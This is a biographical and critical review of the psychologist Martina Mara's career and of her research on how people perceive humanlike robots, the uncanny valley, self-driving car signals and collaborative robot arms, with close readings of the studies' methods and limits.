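# Martina Mara: from the Ars Electronica Futurelab to the chair of robopsychology in Linz

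## Training, early career and the meaning of robopsychology

Martina Mara, born in Linz, Austria, in 1981, is a psychologist of technology. She studies how people experience robots and artificial intelligence (AI), and how engineers would have to design them for people to feel at ease. Since April 2018 she has been a professor at Johannes Kepler University Linz (JKU), where she leads the LIT Robopsychology Lab, a research group at the university's Linz Institute of Technology (LIT). She started as professor of robopsychology and is now professor of psychology of artificial intelligence and robotics. The newer title appears in Ö1's *Generation Z zwischen Robotern und KI* (2026), a discussion that Austrian public radio recorded in November 2025 and broadcast in August 2026. *The Future is Cognitive* (Mara, 2024), a talk announcement, had already used it for her whole time at JKU.

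### A word borrowed from Asimov

The word "robopsychology" comes from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. In his robot stories, the robopsychologist Susan Calvin studies the machines themselves. Some people outside fiction use the word in the same way. In Discover's *I, Robopsychologist, Part 1*, Andrea Kuszewski loosely defines it as the study of the personality and behaviour of intelligent machines, and describes one such job, getting AI systems to learn as people do.

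Mara uses Asimov's word in nearly the opposite sense. Her group adopted it "with a reversal in meaning", she told the magazine of Fronius, an Austrian technology company, because her concern is human well-being rather than the psyche of the robot. In *We Need Human-centered Robotics*, a Volkswagen Foundation interview from around 2019, she was asked who her patients are and answered, "Nobody." In her view, robots have no consciousness or psyche, and no prototype gave reason to expect either in the foreseeable future. In an interview with Eva Reisinger of zeit.de, reprinted in *Martina Mara*, she compared her field to occupational psychology, which deals with the people who work at desks and not with the psyche of the desk.

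Mara's research does not depend on her being right about robot minds. A psychologist can study how people treat a machine as though it had intentions, whatever goes on inside the machine, and can vary the robot's face, voice and movements as experimental conditions. According to JKU, the lab mostly uses the methods of empirical psychology and quantitative social science, and prefers designs that can test cause and effect. The group works in the laboratory, where it can control conditions, and in the field, where results are more likely to hold for ordinary life. It uses interviews and other qualitative methods mainly at the start of a project, to form hypotheses.

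Mara was more specific about well-being when she spoke to Jungnikl-Gossy in *Hat künstliche Intelligenz mehr Hirn als unser Hausverstand?*, naming three basic psychological needs that AI affects. People want autonomy, but algorithms now suggest more and more of their decisions. They want to be competent at something, which becomes harder for a doctor when software analyses an X-ray image faster. They also want relationships with others, but some chat programs act like a friend while merely mirroring what the user has told them.

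Mara told the Volkswagen Foundation that developers have concentrated on making robots interpret people correctly. But people feel uneasy when they cannot tell what a robot will do next, she said, so the robot must also make its own goals clear. By 2024 she was dividing this task into two levels. Before anyone uses a system, the organisation introducing it can explain why it is there, how it works and what its limits are. During use, the system itself can signal how reliable a result is, or which object a robot arm is about to reach for.

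Jungnikl-Gossy presents Mara as the first professor of robot psychology in the world. She may well be the first to hold that title, but the subject is older. An annual conference on human-robot interaction, where Mara's group publishes, held its 21st edition in March 2026, which makes it about twelve years older than her chair. Robopsychology was still only a proposed branch of psychology four years after her appointment. In 2022 Krägeloh, Bharatharaj and colleagues found in *The time is ripe for robopsychology* that no such sub-discipline existed yet. They called for one that would study the psychological consequences of living in societies where robots and AI are becoming common. Their definition, like Mara's, puts people at the centre.

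### From print journalism to psychology

Mara's first career was in the media. Her path to 2022, according to the dated CV at the European Forum Alpbach, an annual conference in Tyrol, and to the records of JKU for the 2002 course and the habilitation:

| Years | Post or qualification | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Basic course in print media | Upper Austrian journalism academy |
| 2003 | Internships in radio, television and print | Various media |
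| 2004–2007 | Print journalist and freelance writer | Vienna |
| 2008 | Master's-level degree in communication science | University of Vienna |
| 2008–2011 | Research associate in design research | EOOS Design and Institute of Design Research Vienna |
| 2010–2014 | Senior researcher | Ars Electronica Futurelab, Linz |
| 2011–2012 | Research associate in work, organisational and media psychology | JKU |
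| 2014 | Doctorate in psychology | University of Koblenz-Landau, Germany |
| 2014–2018 | Key researcher for robopsychology | Ars Electronica Futurelab, Linz |
| 2018 | Professor of robopsychology | JKU |
| 2022 | Habilitation in psychology | University of Erlangen-Nürnberg, Germany |

Her first degree was not in psychology. The earliest post in a psychology department on her CV dates from 2011, three years after she graduated, and her first recorded psychology qualification is her doctorate of 2014. She took it at an institute for communication psychology and media education. Media psychology, which studies how people respond to media, lies between her first subject and her second. In April 2015 the Futurelab still introduced her as its media psychologist in Ars Electronica's *Future Relations* (2015).

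Mara's CV at the European Forum Alpbach lists her at the design institute in Vienna, the Futurelab and JKU in 2011, but it gives only years, so all three posts may have coincided for a few months or not at all. The Futurelab post certainly overlapped with the one at JKU. It also overlapped with her doctorate. Ohio State University gave her a scholarship for international doctoral students in 2011, which suggests that she had begun the doctorate by then. From 2010 she also taught, over the years at six universities and colleges in Linz, Salzburg, Vienna and Munich. Short biographies tend to leave out these overlaps. *Martina Mara at Humanizing AI* (Ars Electronica, 2019), for instance, describes more than a decade of research outside the universities, followed by a professorship. Research posts outside the university did take up most of that time, but she had worked in a JKU department well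 before she became a professor there.

Mara completed her habilitation in psychology four years into her professorship. In German-speaking countries, this post-doctoral qualification certifies that a scholar can teach a subject independently, and scholars traditionally complete it before they get a chair. JKU lists the university that awarded it as Friedrich-Alexander University of Erlangen-Nürnberg, which Mara shortens to the University of Nürnberg.

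### The Futurelab and its robots

Her longest post before the chair was at the Futurelab, the research and development studio of Ars Electronica. Ars Electronica began in 1979 as a festival for art, technology and society in Linz, then a steel town with a smog problem. SPA 12, a robot from New Jersey steered by a human operator, gave the opening speech. Ars Electronica added a prize for computer art in 1987, and in 1996 it opened the Futurelab and a museum, the Ars Electronica Center. *Alchemists of the Future* (Hirsch, 2021) tells the studio's history at length. Three of the Futurelab's own directors edited the book for the studio's 25th anniversary, so it is more reliable on dates and projects than on the quality of the work.

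The studio began because the museum wanted exhibits that nobody sold and that could survive six days a week of public use, with one day for repairs. It therefore needed artists, programmers and engineers in the building. In the foreword to Hirsch's book, the artistic director Gerfried Stocker recalls that companies then came to test practical uses of virtual reality and new user interfaces, and that their interest brought in the money for a permanent laboratory. The first industrial commissions and projects with universities came in 1997, and international corporate clients followed from 2004. The staff has stayed small, at three to five dozen people.

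In its *Press Releases*, Ars Electronica calls the Futurelab an atelier and a laboratory "in equal measure". A company or university brings a technology or a question, and the studio's artists and researchers develop a prototype, installation or exhibition to show the public. Partners get reactions that they would not get in their own showrooms. According to Ars Electronica's *Humanity & Robotinity*, the Futurelab works with robot developers rather than developing its own robots, and looks at what happens when people meet the machines. Artists are among both its staff and its partners. The publication list at JKU includes two 2012 papers that Mara wrote with the artist Hideaki Ogawa and other Futurelab colleagues. Neither title mentions robots; one paper is about "social fabrication" in public spaces, and the other is about an educational kit for designing everyday experiences.

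Robots were all over the building when she arrived in 2010. The museum had reopened the year before in a much larger building, and its new workshop-like spaces included the RoboLab, which Hideaki and Emiko Ogawa had conceived. Visitors could experiment with six-legged walking robots or face Mertz, a robotic head with big eyes and bushy eyebrows that recognised people it had met. Two small robots rode bicycles around the neighbourhood. Hirsch gives a political reason for the display: engineers and companies are now making design decisions that will shape how societies use robots for a long time, and the Futurelab held that the public could only join the discussion about those decisions if it knew the machines at first hand.

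In 2009, Ars Electronica hosted the Geminoid HI-1, a robot that the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University had built as a double of himself. "Geminoid" comes from the Latin for twin. Ars Electronica's *Hiroshi Ishiguro* (2009) announced the android's public debut for that September's festival, where visitors could sit opposite it while a tracking system relayed their facial movements for the robot to copy. The team also placed it, unannounced, at a table in the museum café, with a person controlling it from elsewhere. Ishiguro said the robot was remote-controlled because AI at the time could not yet keep up a long and plausible conversation.

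In 2010 Honda's walking robot ASIMO handed the certificates to the winners at the festival's prize gala, and Honda and the Futurelab began joint research on how people and such robots might get along. The next year Ogawa coined the term "robotinity" for this work, as a counterpart to "humanity". The work explored what it means to be a robot and aimed for a harmonious coexistence of robots and people. An exhibition of the same name ran from 2011 to 2017, with sections on medicine, design and coexistence and a studio where visitors designed social robots. It included Ishiguro's Telenoid, which Ars Electronica's *Android-Human Theater "Sayonara"* describes as a remote-controlled figure that two people on the telephone hold on their laps so that it can convey emotions the line would lose. In the play "Sayonara", an actress and another of Ishiguro's androids appeared on stage together in Linz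 cathedral.

### Humanoids, androids and the uncanny valley

The difference between humanoid robots and androids matters for Mara's work. A humanoid robot has a roughly human body plan, with a head, a trunk, two arms and usually two legs. An android is a humanoid built to resemble a human being closely, down to the skin and hair. ASIMO is a humanoid that is clearly a machine, while the Geminoid is an android.

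A third term, anthropomorphism, refers to people attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to a machine. Very little can trigger it. In Reisinger's interview, Mara gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that seems to roll towards someone because it wants to. It can happen even to people who know they are dealing with a machine. Horst Hörtner, the head of the Futurelab, visited Ishiguro's laboratory in Osaka before the 2009 festival and talked with Ishiguro through the Geminoid. Hirsch reports that when Hörtner, curious about the material of its skin, raised a hand to touch its face, he felt a strong reluctance, as one would with a business partner.

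The uncanny valley is the hypothesis that people like a robot better the more human it looks, but only up to a point. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori formulated it in 1970. It can be drawn as a curve on a graph, with how human a robot looks on the horizontal axis and how much people like it on the vertical axis. The curve starts with plainly mechanical machines and climbs as robots acquire heads, eyes and limbs. Shortly before full human likeness it drops sharply, because people find a robot that is almost right eerie. The curve recovers at full likeness, and the valley is the dip between the two high points.

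Mara has drawn a practical rule from the first half of that curve. She told the Volkswagen Foundation that robots may have a head and eyes but should remain clearly recognisable as machines, and that silicone skin and artificial hair make them frightening. Designers who follow this rule stop before the drop, so it does not depend on whether people would welcome a perfect copy of a human, as the recovery at the far right of the curve suggests.

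The cause of the drop is less clear, and she said in the same interview that researchers do not fully agree on it. One possible explanation is that observers cannot decide whether the robot is a human or a machine, and so do not know what to expect of it. She added a second source of unease, the fear of being replaced, which a humanlike robot provokes more readily than a mechanical-looking one. But a robot could seem threatening as a rival without looking eerie, so dislike of a humanlike robot is not necessarily evidence for Mori's curve.

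Mara had seen the effect before she could explain it. She recalled that when the Futurelab exhibited humanlike robots, many visitors literally recoiled from them in fear. Her recollection includes no count of visitors' reactions, and Hirsch's account of the café in 2009 differs slightly from it. In that account, the other guests took some time to notice the android, and only some of them then found it strange.

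According to her CV at the European Forum Alpbach, Mara was a senior researcher at the Futurelab from 2010 to 2014 and then a key researcher with robopsychology as her stated field, though Hirsch already calls her a key researcher in connection with a 2013 project. Much of her work was research and development with outside partners, including international technology companies. She also explained her work to the public. In April 2015 she gave a talk, aimed mainly at school pupils, about delivery drones, self-driving vehicles and robotic nurses. Ars Electronica announced beforehand that the talk's central question would be whether people prefer robots to be as humanlike as possible or whether machines should stay recognisable as machines. She had finished a doctoral thesis on humanlike robots in 2014.

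## The doctoral work on how people react to humanlike robots

Mara's doctoral thesis, *Exploring the Uncanny Valley* (2014), is about Mori's curve. It is written in English and runs to 169 pages. According to its subtitle, it combines theoretical and experimental investigations of how users perceive humanlike robots. Ars Electronica describes its subject as users' acceptance of anthropomorphic machines. The German National Library files it under electrical engineering and electronics, although the doctorate is in psychology.

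Mara's regular co-author in those years was the psychologist Markus Appel, who had studied how fictional stories change readers' attitudes. The Futurelab had robots and a steady supply of visitors to try them on. In 2013 both Mara and Appel listed the department of education and psychology at Johannes Kepler University Linz (JKU) as an address, and Appel also worked at the institute in Koblenz-Landau where Mara took her doctorate. JKU's publication list includes three papers by Mara and Appel on humanlike robots from 2013 to 2015. The papers date from the same period as her thesis but are not necessarily chapters of it.

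### The Telenoid experiment

Mara and Appel wanted to know whether a story could make an eerie robot less eerie. They drew on psychology's meaning maintenance model, which holds that people expect things to fit together in familiar ways, feel uneasy when something does not, and then try to restore a sense of meaning. An android is likely to cause this unease because it looks partly like a person and partly like a thing. Fiction might help because a story gives its characters a place and a purpose.

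Their robot was the Telenoid, the remote-controlled figure from Ishiguro's laboratory. It is the size of a puppet, with a human face, a bald head, and stumps instead of arms and legs. For *Tell Me Your Story, Robot* (2013), Mara, Appel and colleagues recruited 75 visitors to the Ars Electronica Center, aged 17 to 68, who had never come across the robot. In the entrance hall, they assigned each person at random to read a one-page science fiction story about it, a one-page factual leaflet, or nothing. Each visitor then sat on a sofa in an exhibition hall, held the robot and talked with it for five minutes. A museum employee, who did not know who had read what, spoke through the Telenoid and asked everyone prepared questions, such as how they had travelled to the museum. Afterwards the visitors filled in a questionnaire.

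Both texts described the robot's appearance, abilities and purposes, such as helping older people stay in touch with their families. The leaflet was adapted from the one that ordinary visitors got. In the passage of the story quoted in The Mary Sue's *Giving a Robot an Origin Story*, the Telenoids are a species from a place called Telvikos. When two people on Earth who live far apart want to talk, a Telenoid travels to them through time and space.

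Visitors who had read the story found the robot less eerie than those in either of the other groups, according to *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015). The leaflet, which gave basic facts about the robot, had no comparable effect. Story readers also rated the robot more useful, giving it an average of 5.24 on a 7-point scale, against 4.50 after the leaflet and 3.92 after no text. The choice of text accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in these usefulness ratings. Mara and Appel published the usefulness and eeriness results separately, two years apart, but both come from the same experiment with the same visitors, so they do not independently support each other.

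The visitors also rated how likely they were to get a Telenoid for their own home. Story readers averaged 3.95, just under the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.74 for leaflet readers and 2.94 for those given no text. The Mary Sue reported that story readers were a third more likely to want to take the robot home, but the paper compares average ratings and does not count how many people wanted one.

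The proposed explanation for the lower eeriness is that the story made the Telenoid seem more humanlike, since story readers rated it that way and this rating mediated the effect in the statistical analysis. This is odd, because on a simple reading of Mori's curve, a robot that is eerie because it has come too close to a human should become eerier when people see it as more human. More likeness would reduce eeriness if the Telenoid were on the far side of the valley, but a puppet without limbs is hardly a near-perfect copy of a person. It seems likelier that two kinds of likeness are involved. Mori's horizontal axis describes how a robot looks, and the Telenoid looked the same to everyone, but the story changed what visitors took it to be.

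The evidence for the mediation is weaker than the evidence for the difference between the groups. Mara and Appel assigned the texts at random, so they have good grounds for attributing that difference to the story. But visitors reported both perceived human likeness and eeriness after the conversation, and someone who felt at ease with the robot may have called it more human for that reason.

The groups were also small. The statistical tests in the 2013 paper cover only 72 people, about 24 per group, and OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2015), a summary on a blog about the psychology of fiction, also gives 72 participants rather than 75. All the participants had chosen to visit a technology museum. Mara and her co-authors, who included Ishiguro, acknowledged that they had tested a single robot, relied on self-reports and had not studied long-term effects.

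The comparison of the two texts has a further problem. The researchers meant them to differ only in narrative form, but the story about a species from Telvikos also presents the robot as a kind of being, while the leaflet presents it as a device. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of storytelling from the effect of presenting the robot as a being. A second story that treated the Telenoid as an appliance might have separated the two.

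*Meaning Through Fiction*, a 2016 paper by Appel, Mara and two colleagues, tested the same idea without a physical robot. People who had watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of humanoids than people who had watched a control film. This fits the claim that fiction supplies meaning, but people can understand what a robot is and still find it creepy.

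### The head-tilt experiments

In *Effects of lateral head tilt on user perceptions* (2015), Mara and Appel also varied pictures of the robot itself, to study how people perceive it when it tilts its head to one side. Quartz's *Scientists now know how to make robots less creepy looking* quotes their reasoning that people associate the gesture with submission, appeasement or a request for protection. It exposes the carotid artery and makes a person slightly shorter. A robot with a tilted head might therefore seem less threatening.

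They ran two experiments, with 402 and 253 participants, using edited photographs of three robots: Honda's ASIMO; Kojiro, a University of Tokyo humanoid with a skeleton and artificial muscles; and the Telenoid. Each robot appeared with its head upright or tilted 10 or 20 degrees to the left or right. Because the robot stayed the same from picture to picture, any difference in the ratings had to come from the angle.

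| Rating | Effect of a tilted head compared with an upright one |
|---|---|
| Human likeness | Higher |
| Cuteness | Higher |
| Spine-tinglingness | Higher |
| Warmth, eeriness, attractiveness, dominance | No effect, or an effect that varied with the robot |

The results only moderately supported the appeasement idea. It would most directly predict more warmth and less dominance, but neither appeared consistently. Quartz's headline about less creepy robots overstates the results, because eeriness did not reliably fall and spine-tinglingness, a shiver that need not be pleasant, increased.

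A tilted head made the robots seem more human, as the story had done for the Telenoid, but it did not reliably make them less eerie. Seeing a robot as more human does not seem to be enough to reduce eeriness. This suggests that more of the reduction in the Telenoid experiment came from the story itself.

The head-tilt experiments had several hundred participants, which makes them statistically much stronger than the Telenoid experiment, but the participants saw photographs instead of meeting a robot. A photograph can't show the movement of a head tilt, its timing in a conversation or what it is perhaps replying to. Three robots are also too few to draw Mori's curve. ASIMO, Kojiro and the Telenoid differ in size, colour, face and build as well as in human likeness, and any of these differences could explain why people prefer one to another.

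### The meta-analysis of 2022

To test the curve itself, Mara needed ratings of many more robots, so she pooled other people's studies. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs, 2022) combined 49 studies with 3,556 participants and 131 ratings of robots. Timo Gnambs works at the Leibniz Institute for Educational Trajectories in Bamberg, and Appel had by then moved to the University of Würzburg.

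All the studies used the Godspeed questionnaire, a standard instrument in robotics with separate scales for human likeness and likeability, each usually running from 1 to 5. The two scales correspond roughly to the axes of Mori's graph, so each rated robot can be plotted as a point on it. The authors accepted only real robots or close reproductions of them, whether people met them or saw them in a photograph or video. They excluded drawings, virtual characters and morphs, which are computer-generated blends of a robot and a human picture. Mara's own Telenoid experiment is not among the 49 studies.

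Mori's curve has two turning points, so the authors fitted the data with a third-degree polynomial, the simplest equation that allows for two. Likeability rose as robots became more humanlike, up to a score of about 4 out of 5 for human-likeness, and then levelled off without dropping.

But hardly any robots in the data were humanlike enough to test for a drop. The median score for human likeness was 2.61, almost none of the averages exceeded 3.5, and the highest was 4.14. The curve therefore flattens near the end of the data, and Mori's valley would lie at higher scores. Mara and colleagues concluded that they could neither confirm nor reject the drop or the recovery after it. They did find a modest relationship between human likeness and likeability, with human likeness explaining about 5 per cent of the differences in likeability between samples.

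They were less cautious about movement. Mori had supposed that movement would deepen the valley, but they rejected this because the curve looked much the same for moving and static robots. The data hardly support such a firm conclusion. Only 19 of the results came from static robots, and the people who coded the studies often disagreed about whether a robot had moved (their agreement was 0.31, where 1 is perfect). More importantly, almost none of the robots were in the valley, so the test could not show whether movement deepens it.

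Other gaps come from how roboticists run their studies. A third of the ratings were of one model, NAO, a small humanoid that is clearly a machine. The typical sample had 21 people, mostly students or university staff. Citing another team's comparison, Mara and colleagues point out that 20 people per group are too few to show that men are heavier than women. They also note that other questionnaires measure uncanniness or discomfort more directly. Someone can like a robot and still find it eerie, which a likeability scale might miss.

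### Tests that found the valley

A second meta-analysis from the same period, *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and Macdorman, 2022), had a different result. It combined 72 studies that had used many kinds of images and measures, and found a large overall effect. The two results are compatible, because Mara and colleagues included only real robots, few of which looked almost human. Artificial images fill that gap, but they can be disturbing for other reasons, such as when a badly aligned morph has two noses.

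Appel had himself found the uncanny valley using morphs. *The Topography of the Uncanny Valley and Individuals' Need for Structure*, a 2017 paper he wrote with Tanja Lischetzke and two others, reports it in two experiments, with 226 and 336 participants. In the second, the dip was deeper for people who react badly to a lack of structure. That would fit the meaning maintenance account, but the first experiment, which used a coarser scale of human likeness, did not show this difference.

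Photographs of many existing robots avoid both difficulties. Yamaguchi, in *Item-level implicit affective measures reveal the uncanny valley of robot faces* (2025), had 207 people rate such faces for how human they looked and how pleasant or creepy it would be to deal with them, say at a museum's information desk. The valley appeared. Yamaguchi then tested 50 of the faces with two tasks that measure feelings indirectly:

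- **Affective priming.** A face flashes up before a word, and the participant judges whether the word is positive or negative. A face that people dislike slows them down on positive words.
- **Single-category implicit association test.** Participants respond to robot faces with the key for positive words in some rounds and with the key for negative words in others. The difference in speed and errors indicates how they feel about each face.

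Both tasks also produced a valley, so it is not just a result of how people use rating scales. This supports Mara's advice to keep robots recognisable as machines better than her own meta-analysis does, because the meta-analysis covers few robots that depart from that advice. The finding may not hold for everyone, though. Yamaguchi recruited only people aged 18 to 40 because an earlier study had found no valley in older adults, and older people are among the intended users of robots like the Telenoid.

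A smaller comparison, *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks* (2025), used items from the same questionnaire as Mara's meta-analysis and included androids, which the meta-analysis lacked. Androids scored worse than both mechanical robots and real human faces for liking and friendliness, and made people feel less relaxed. But the ratings of androids and mechanical robots were usually closer to each other than to those of humans, and each category had only eight examples.

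Newer work has looked at what causes the drop. Mara guessed that people do not know what to expect of an almost human robot. Yamaguchi, Bautista and Daly (2026), in *Electrophysiological Correlates of the Uncanny Valley*, recorded brain activity while people looked at robot faces. The N400, a response linked to violated expectations, followed a curve similar to that of the liking ratings. The recordings showed surprisingly little sign of an emotional reaction, which is hard to reconcile with the indirect measures of feeling from the year before.

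Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, turned the idea about expectations into an equation. In their model, an observer has two categories, robot and human, and for each a typical degree of human likeness and a spread around it. If *y* is how human something looks, its appeal is

*A(y)* = *P*(robot | *y*) · ln *p*(*y* | robot) + *P*(human | *y*) · ln *p*(*y* | human)

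Each logarithm is low when such an appearance would be surprising for that category, and the weights are the probabilities that the observer assigns to the two categories. Something that looks clearly like a robot or clearly like a human fits one category well. Something in between fits neither, and its appeal drops.

They tested the model with morphs, and familiarity ratings did fall at intermediate human likeness. The fall was smaller when they blurred the morph, as the model predicts, since a blurred picture is weaker evidence of a misfit. Showing people a sharp picture of a robot beforehand, which gives them a more definite idea of what robots look like, raised the ratings of robot-like faces. Showing a blurred one did not make in-between faces more acceptable, although the model predicts that it should, by making that idea less definite. This failed prediction is the one closest to the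 Telenoid experiment, in which Mara and Appel also changed people's expectations without changing the robot, but used a story rather than a blurred picture.

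## From robot cars at the Futurelab to the professorship in Linz

People near a self-driving car may not know what it will do next, even though the car does not look human and so cannot fall into the uncanny valley. Mara began working on this problem at the Futurelab in 2013, the year before she finished her thesis, in a joint project with Mercedes-Benz. She continued the work when she moved to the university in 2018, where her laboratory has since studied the problem with factory robots and with software that identifies mushrooms.

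### Crossing the road without eye contact

At a crossing, a driver usually lets a waiting pedestrian know with a look or a hand gesture that it is safe to walk. A self-driving car has no driver to do this. Christopher Lindinger, the Futurelab's director of research and innovations, described the problem in a 2014 interview with Ars Electronica. Mara made the same point to the German broadcaster DW in *The self-driving car in the city of the future* (2015). She wanted even a small child to be able to tell within a second whether such a car had seen them.

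The partners had in mind a harder case than an ordinary crossing, which Ars Electronica describes as a "shared space" without lanes where people and cars have equal rights and pass each other considerately. Signals must go both ways, because people also need to be able to summon a car or tell it to park.

Mara's main concern was the loss of control. In the 2014 interview, she said people could find it "pretty creepy" if cars settled right of way at a junction among themselves in a way bystanders could not follow. She therefore wanted cars to signal their current state and next move, even when this served no technical purpose. Automotive World reported that she also wanted robots to make clear as quickly as possible how intelligent they are and which forms of communication they can use.

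In 2014 Mercedes-Benz held a three-day robotics event in Berlin, planned with the Futurelab. Journalists and specialists discussed what a common language for people and cars might look like. A car would have to distinguish commands from the gestures people make while they chat, and it was unclear whether any gestures mean the same thing all over the world.

Visitors to the event could try out some of these signals. Three quadcopters from the Futurelab's Spaxels, a swarm with LED lights, stood in for cars in a space of about eight by eight metres. The team named them Carl, Gottlieb and Mercédès. Visitors could summon a quadcopter by raising an arm and stop it with a halt gesture, or use spoken commands and a "magic" key object. The quadcopters responded with coloured light codes, for instance to show that they had detected someone or were about to brake. Lindinger preferred quadcopters to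 a virtual simulation because people could feel their physical presence, including the gusts of wind.

Ground robots followed at the Ars Electronica festival in September 2015. The robots in Ars Electronica's *Shared Space Bots* used LEDs to show their state and intentions, and projectors could add images on the floor. Mercedes-Benz brought a research car that used similar signals. Alexander Mankowsky, a futurologist at its parent company Daimler who also worked on the robots, told DW that the car could project a pedestrian crossing onto the ground in front of it.

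### The Robotic Road Lab and its prize

A demonstration can show that people enjoy a signal but not whether it helps them, so the team set up the Robotic Road Lab for controlled studies. The lab was a simulation space of the same eight by eight metres, with drones, ground robots and projections. Cameras and sensors recorded the positions of robots and people in real time, so the researchers could measure how people moved as well as ask them what they thought. Mara was responsible for the content of the research, and Lindinger and his colleague Roland Haring for the technology.

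The first controlled study tested an LED signal with which a mobile robot announced that it was going to brake. According to Ars Electronica's press release *The Futurelab Is the Recipient of a 2017 KFV–Curatorium for Traffic Safety* (2017), the signal made the robot significantly easier to understand, and people moved more efficiently and safely through the simulated traffic. The result is plausible, but the release gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effects, and the team does not seem to have published them elsewhere, so outsiders cannot judge how large the benefit was. JKU's publication list includes a paper that is probably about this study, *When Humans and Robots Share the Road* by Mara, Lindinger, Haring and two others, but it is listed as "in progress" next to work that came out in 2020.

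Later research points to a risk in signals that people find easy to follow. *Hello, is it me you're stopping for* (Lee et al., 2024) tested how pedestrians react to displays on the outside of automated vehicles. A familiar display made them more likely to cross, whether or not the vehicle was giving way, and led to more collisions than an unfamiliar one. Participants could also tell that a vehicle was yielding from the way it slowed down. Moving efficiently through traffic, which counted as a success in Linz, is therefore an advantage only if the signal is correct.

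On 22 June 2017 the Robotic Road Lab received a research prize from the KFV, the Austrian Road Safety Board. An international jury awarded prizes in three categories. Ars Electronica credits the project to a Futurelab team led by Mara, working with Mercedes-Benz. It does not mention a ranking, but Mara's biography at the European Forum Alpbach lists the prize as second place. According to the English release, each prizewinner receives €15,000, but the German original (Ars Electronica 2017) mentions only prize money of €15,000 for the winners, which could be the total.

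### The professorship

Mara moved to JKU in April 2018, less than a year after the prize. Her laboratory was part of the Linz Institute of Technology, so she worked among engineers. She gave her inaugural lecture on 5 November 2018, sharing the programme with Alois Zoitl, whose subject was control systems for adaptable factories.

Johannes Kepler University Linz's *LIT Inaugural Lectures* lists Mara's institute as "Psychology of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics", although she was then professor of robopsychology. Unless the university has since edited the page, the wording of her present title has been in use for almost as long as the chair has existed.

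The lecture, "Towards a Human-Centered Age of AI and Robotics", began with how the media depict intelligent machines, usually as androids. This image unsettles many people and suggests that machines will replace them. Mara argued for machines that complement people instead. To make the technology less mysterious, she proposed explaining basic technical concepts to the public and designing machines that can explain themselves, and her laboratory later tested both approaches.

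Jungnikl-Gossy calls Mara the world's first professor of robot psychology, as does the biographical note in *Martina Mara*. The university did not describe her that way when it announced her lecture.

### How to read a robot arm

At JKU, Mara turned from cars to cobots, collaborative robots that are light and safe enough to work beside people without a cage. The person next to a cobot needs to know which object it will pick up, which way it will move and whether it is waiting for something. But a cobot may be little more than an arm with a gripper, with no face to show any of this.

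These were the questions behind CoBot Studio, a project that Mara led from June 2019 to November 2022. The Austrian Research Promotion Agency (FFG) funded it under a programme for experimental, interdisciplinary work. According to Ars Electronica's *CoBot Studio* (2019), the Futurelab was again a partner, alongside the companies Blue Danube Robotics and Polycular, the University of Salzburg's Center for Human-Computer Interaction, Joanneum Robotics and the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the agency's project record, FFG's *CoBot Studio*, the partners chose games as their method because games let researchers vary a robot's signals under controlled conditions and attract many participants.

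The robot in all three of the project's studies was CHIMERA, an industrial arm on a wheeled platform. In the first study, 122 people worked with a digital copy of it in virtual reality (VR) and had to predict where it was heading. Mara, Busch and Meyer (2023), in *Praxis-Guidelines zur Gestaltung von Mensch-Roboter-Zusammenarbeit*, report how often they were right, averaged over six rounds:

| Signal from the robot | Correct predictions (per cent) |
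|---|---|
| Movement | 65 |
| Movement and light | 55 |
| Light | 52 |
| None | 46 |

People who saw only the movement signal were right significantly more often than the other groups. They also found the robot easier to understand than did people who saw no signal or only a light. Those who found it easier to understand tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it. Lights alone did little better than no signal, and adding them to the movement signal seems to have made that signal less effective.

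This is compatible with the braking light in the Robotic Road Lab, which only had to indicate that something was about to happen. The cobot's signal had to indicate a place. An arm can point to a place, while a light needs a code that people must first learn. Mara and her co-authors add that factories are already full of lights and sounds, which is a practical reason to prefer movement.

The same participants also watched the robot reach for objects at close range. In some versions it first turned its gripper or the base of its arm towards the object it was going to take. People found these movements easier to understand and could predict the object earlier, though not more accurately. Their trust in the robot did not change. Turning first lets the robot signal its target without interrupting its work.

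Mara and colleagues conclude that a robot's movements should be as human as possible. This is compatible with Mara's advice to keep robots recognisable as machines, because that advice is about appearance. But the conclusion goes further than the experiment, in which they compared arms that turned early with arms that moved conventionally. They did not vary how human the movement was as a whole, and an early turn may help simply because it gives people information sooner.

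### The underwater game of 2022

The project's last test brought in the physical robot. It took place in Deep Space 8K, a hall at the Ars Electronica Center with 16-by-9-metre projections on one wall and the floor. Participants wore 3D glasses and worked with CHIMERA to clear rubbish from a virtual underwater landscape. Haring told Ars Electronica that the challenge was to let people act together with a real robot in a virtual world.

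The tasks required the player and the robot to communicate. In one, the player could reveal whether a piece of algae was red or blue, but only the robot could collect the red pieces and only the player the blue ones, so each had to beckon the other over. In another, the robot carried a capsule towards one of three hatches while its elbow joint kept adjusting to point at the right one, and the player had to guess which it was.

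In *Teaming with a Robot in Mixed Reality*, Leichtmann, Meneweger and colleagues (2024) examined whether explaining a robot to people beforehand helps. They analysed data from 61 of the 68 people who played the game. Before playing, 31 of the 61 watched a 55-second tutorial on safety and technical details. The other 30 watched a three-and-a-half-minute tutorial that also covered the robot's signals and the gestures it would respond to.

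Participants rated the long tutorial much more highly, by almost one and a half standard deviations. But it did not make them trust the robot more, understand it better or finish the tasks faster. Trust rose in both groups after the tutorial and then stayed about the same during the game. Since everyone watched one tutorial or the other, the experiment cannot show how much of that rise came from the information and how much from getting used to the situation.

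An earlier VR version of the game, tested with 42 people, had produced a different pattern. Trust grew during the game among those who had seen the detailed tutorial and tended to fall among the others. With samples this small, either result could be due to chance. Leichtmann and his co-authors say their experiment may have been too small to detect the effects they were looking for. They also note that 82 per cent of participants had a university degree and that some stopped playing to admire the scenery.

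Interviews with 37 participants showed the problems more clearly. Many could not tell whether the robot had registered a gesture, or exactly where its arm was pointing. Some wondered whether the lights near the floor were a response to them, but the lights only showed whether the robot was moving or standing still. A few suspected that the robot was acting at random. Even people who had seen the long tutorial worked out the gestures by trial and error. The robot had no signal to acknowledge a gesture, unlike the quadcopters of 2014, which had a light code for this.

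### A cobot and its virtual twin

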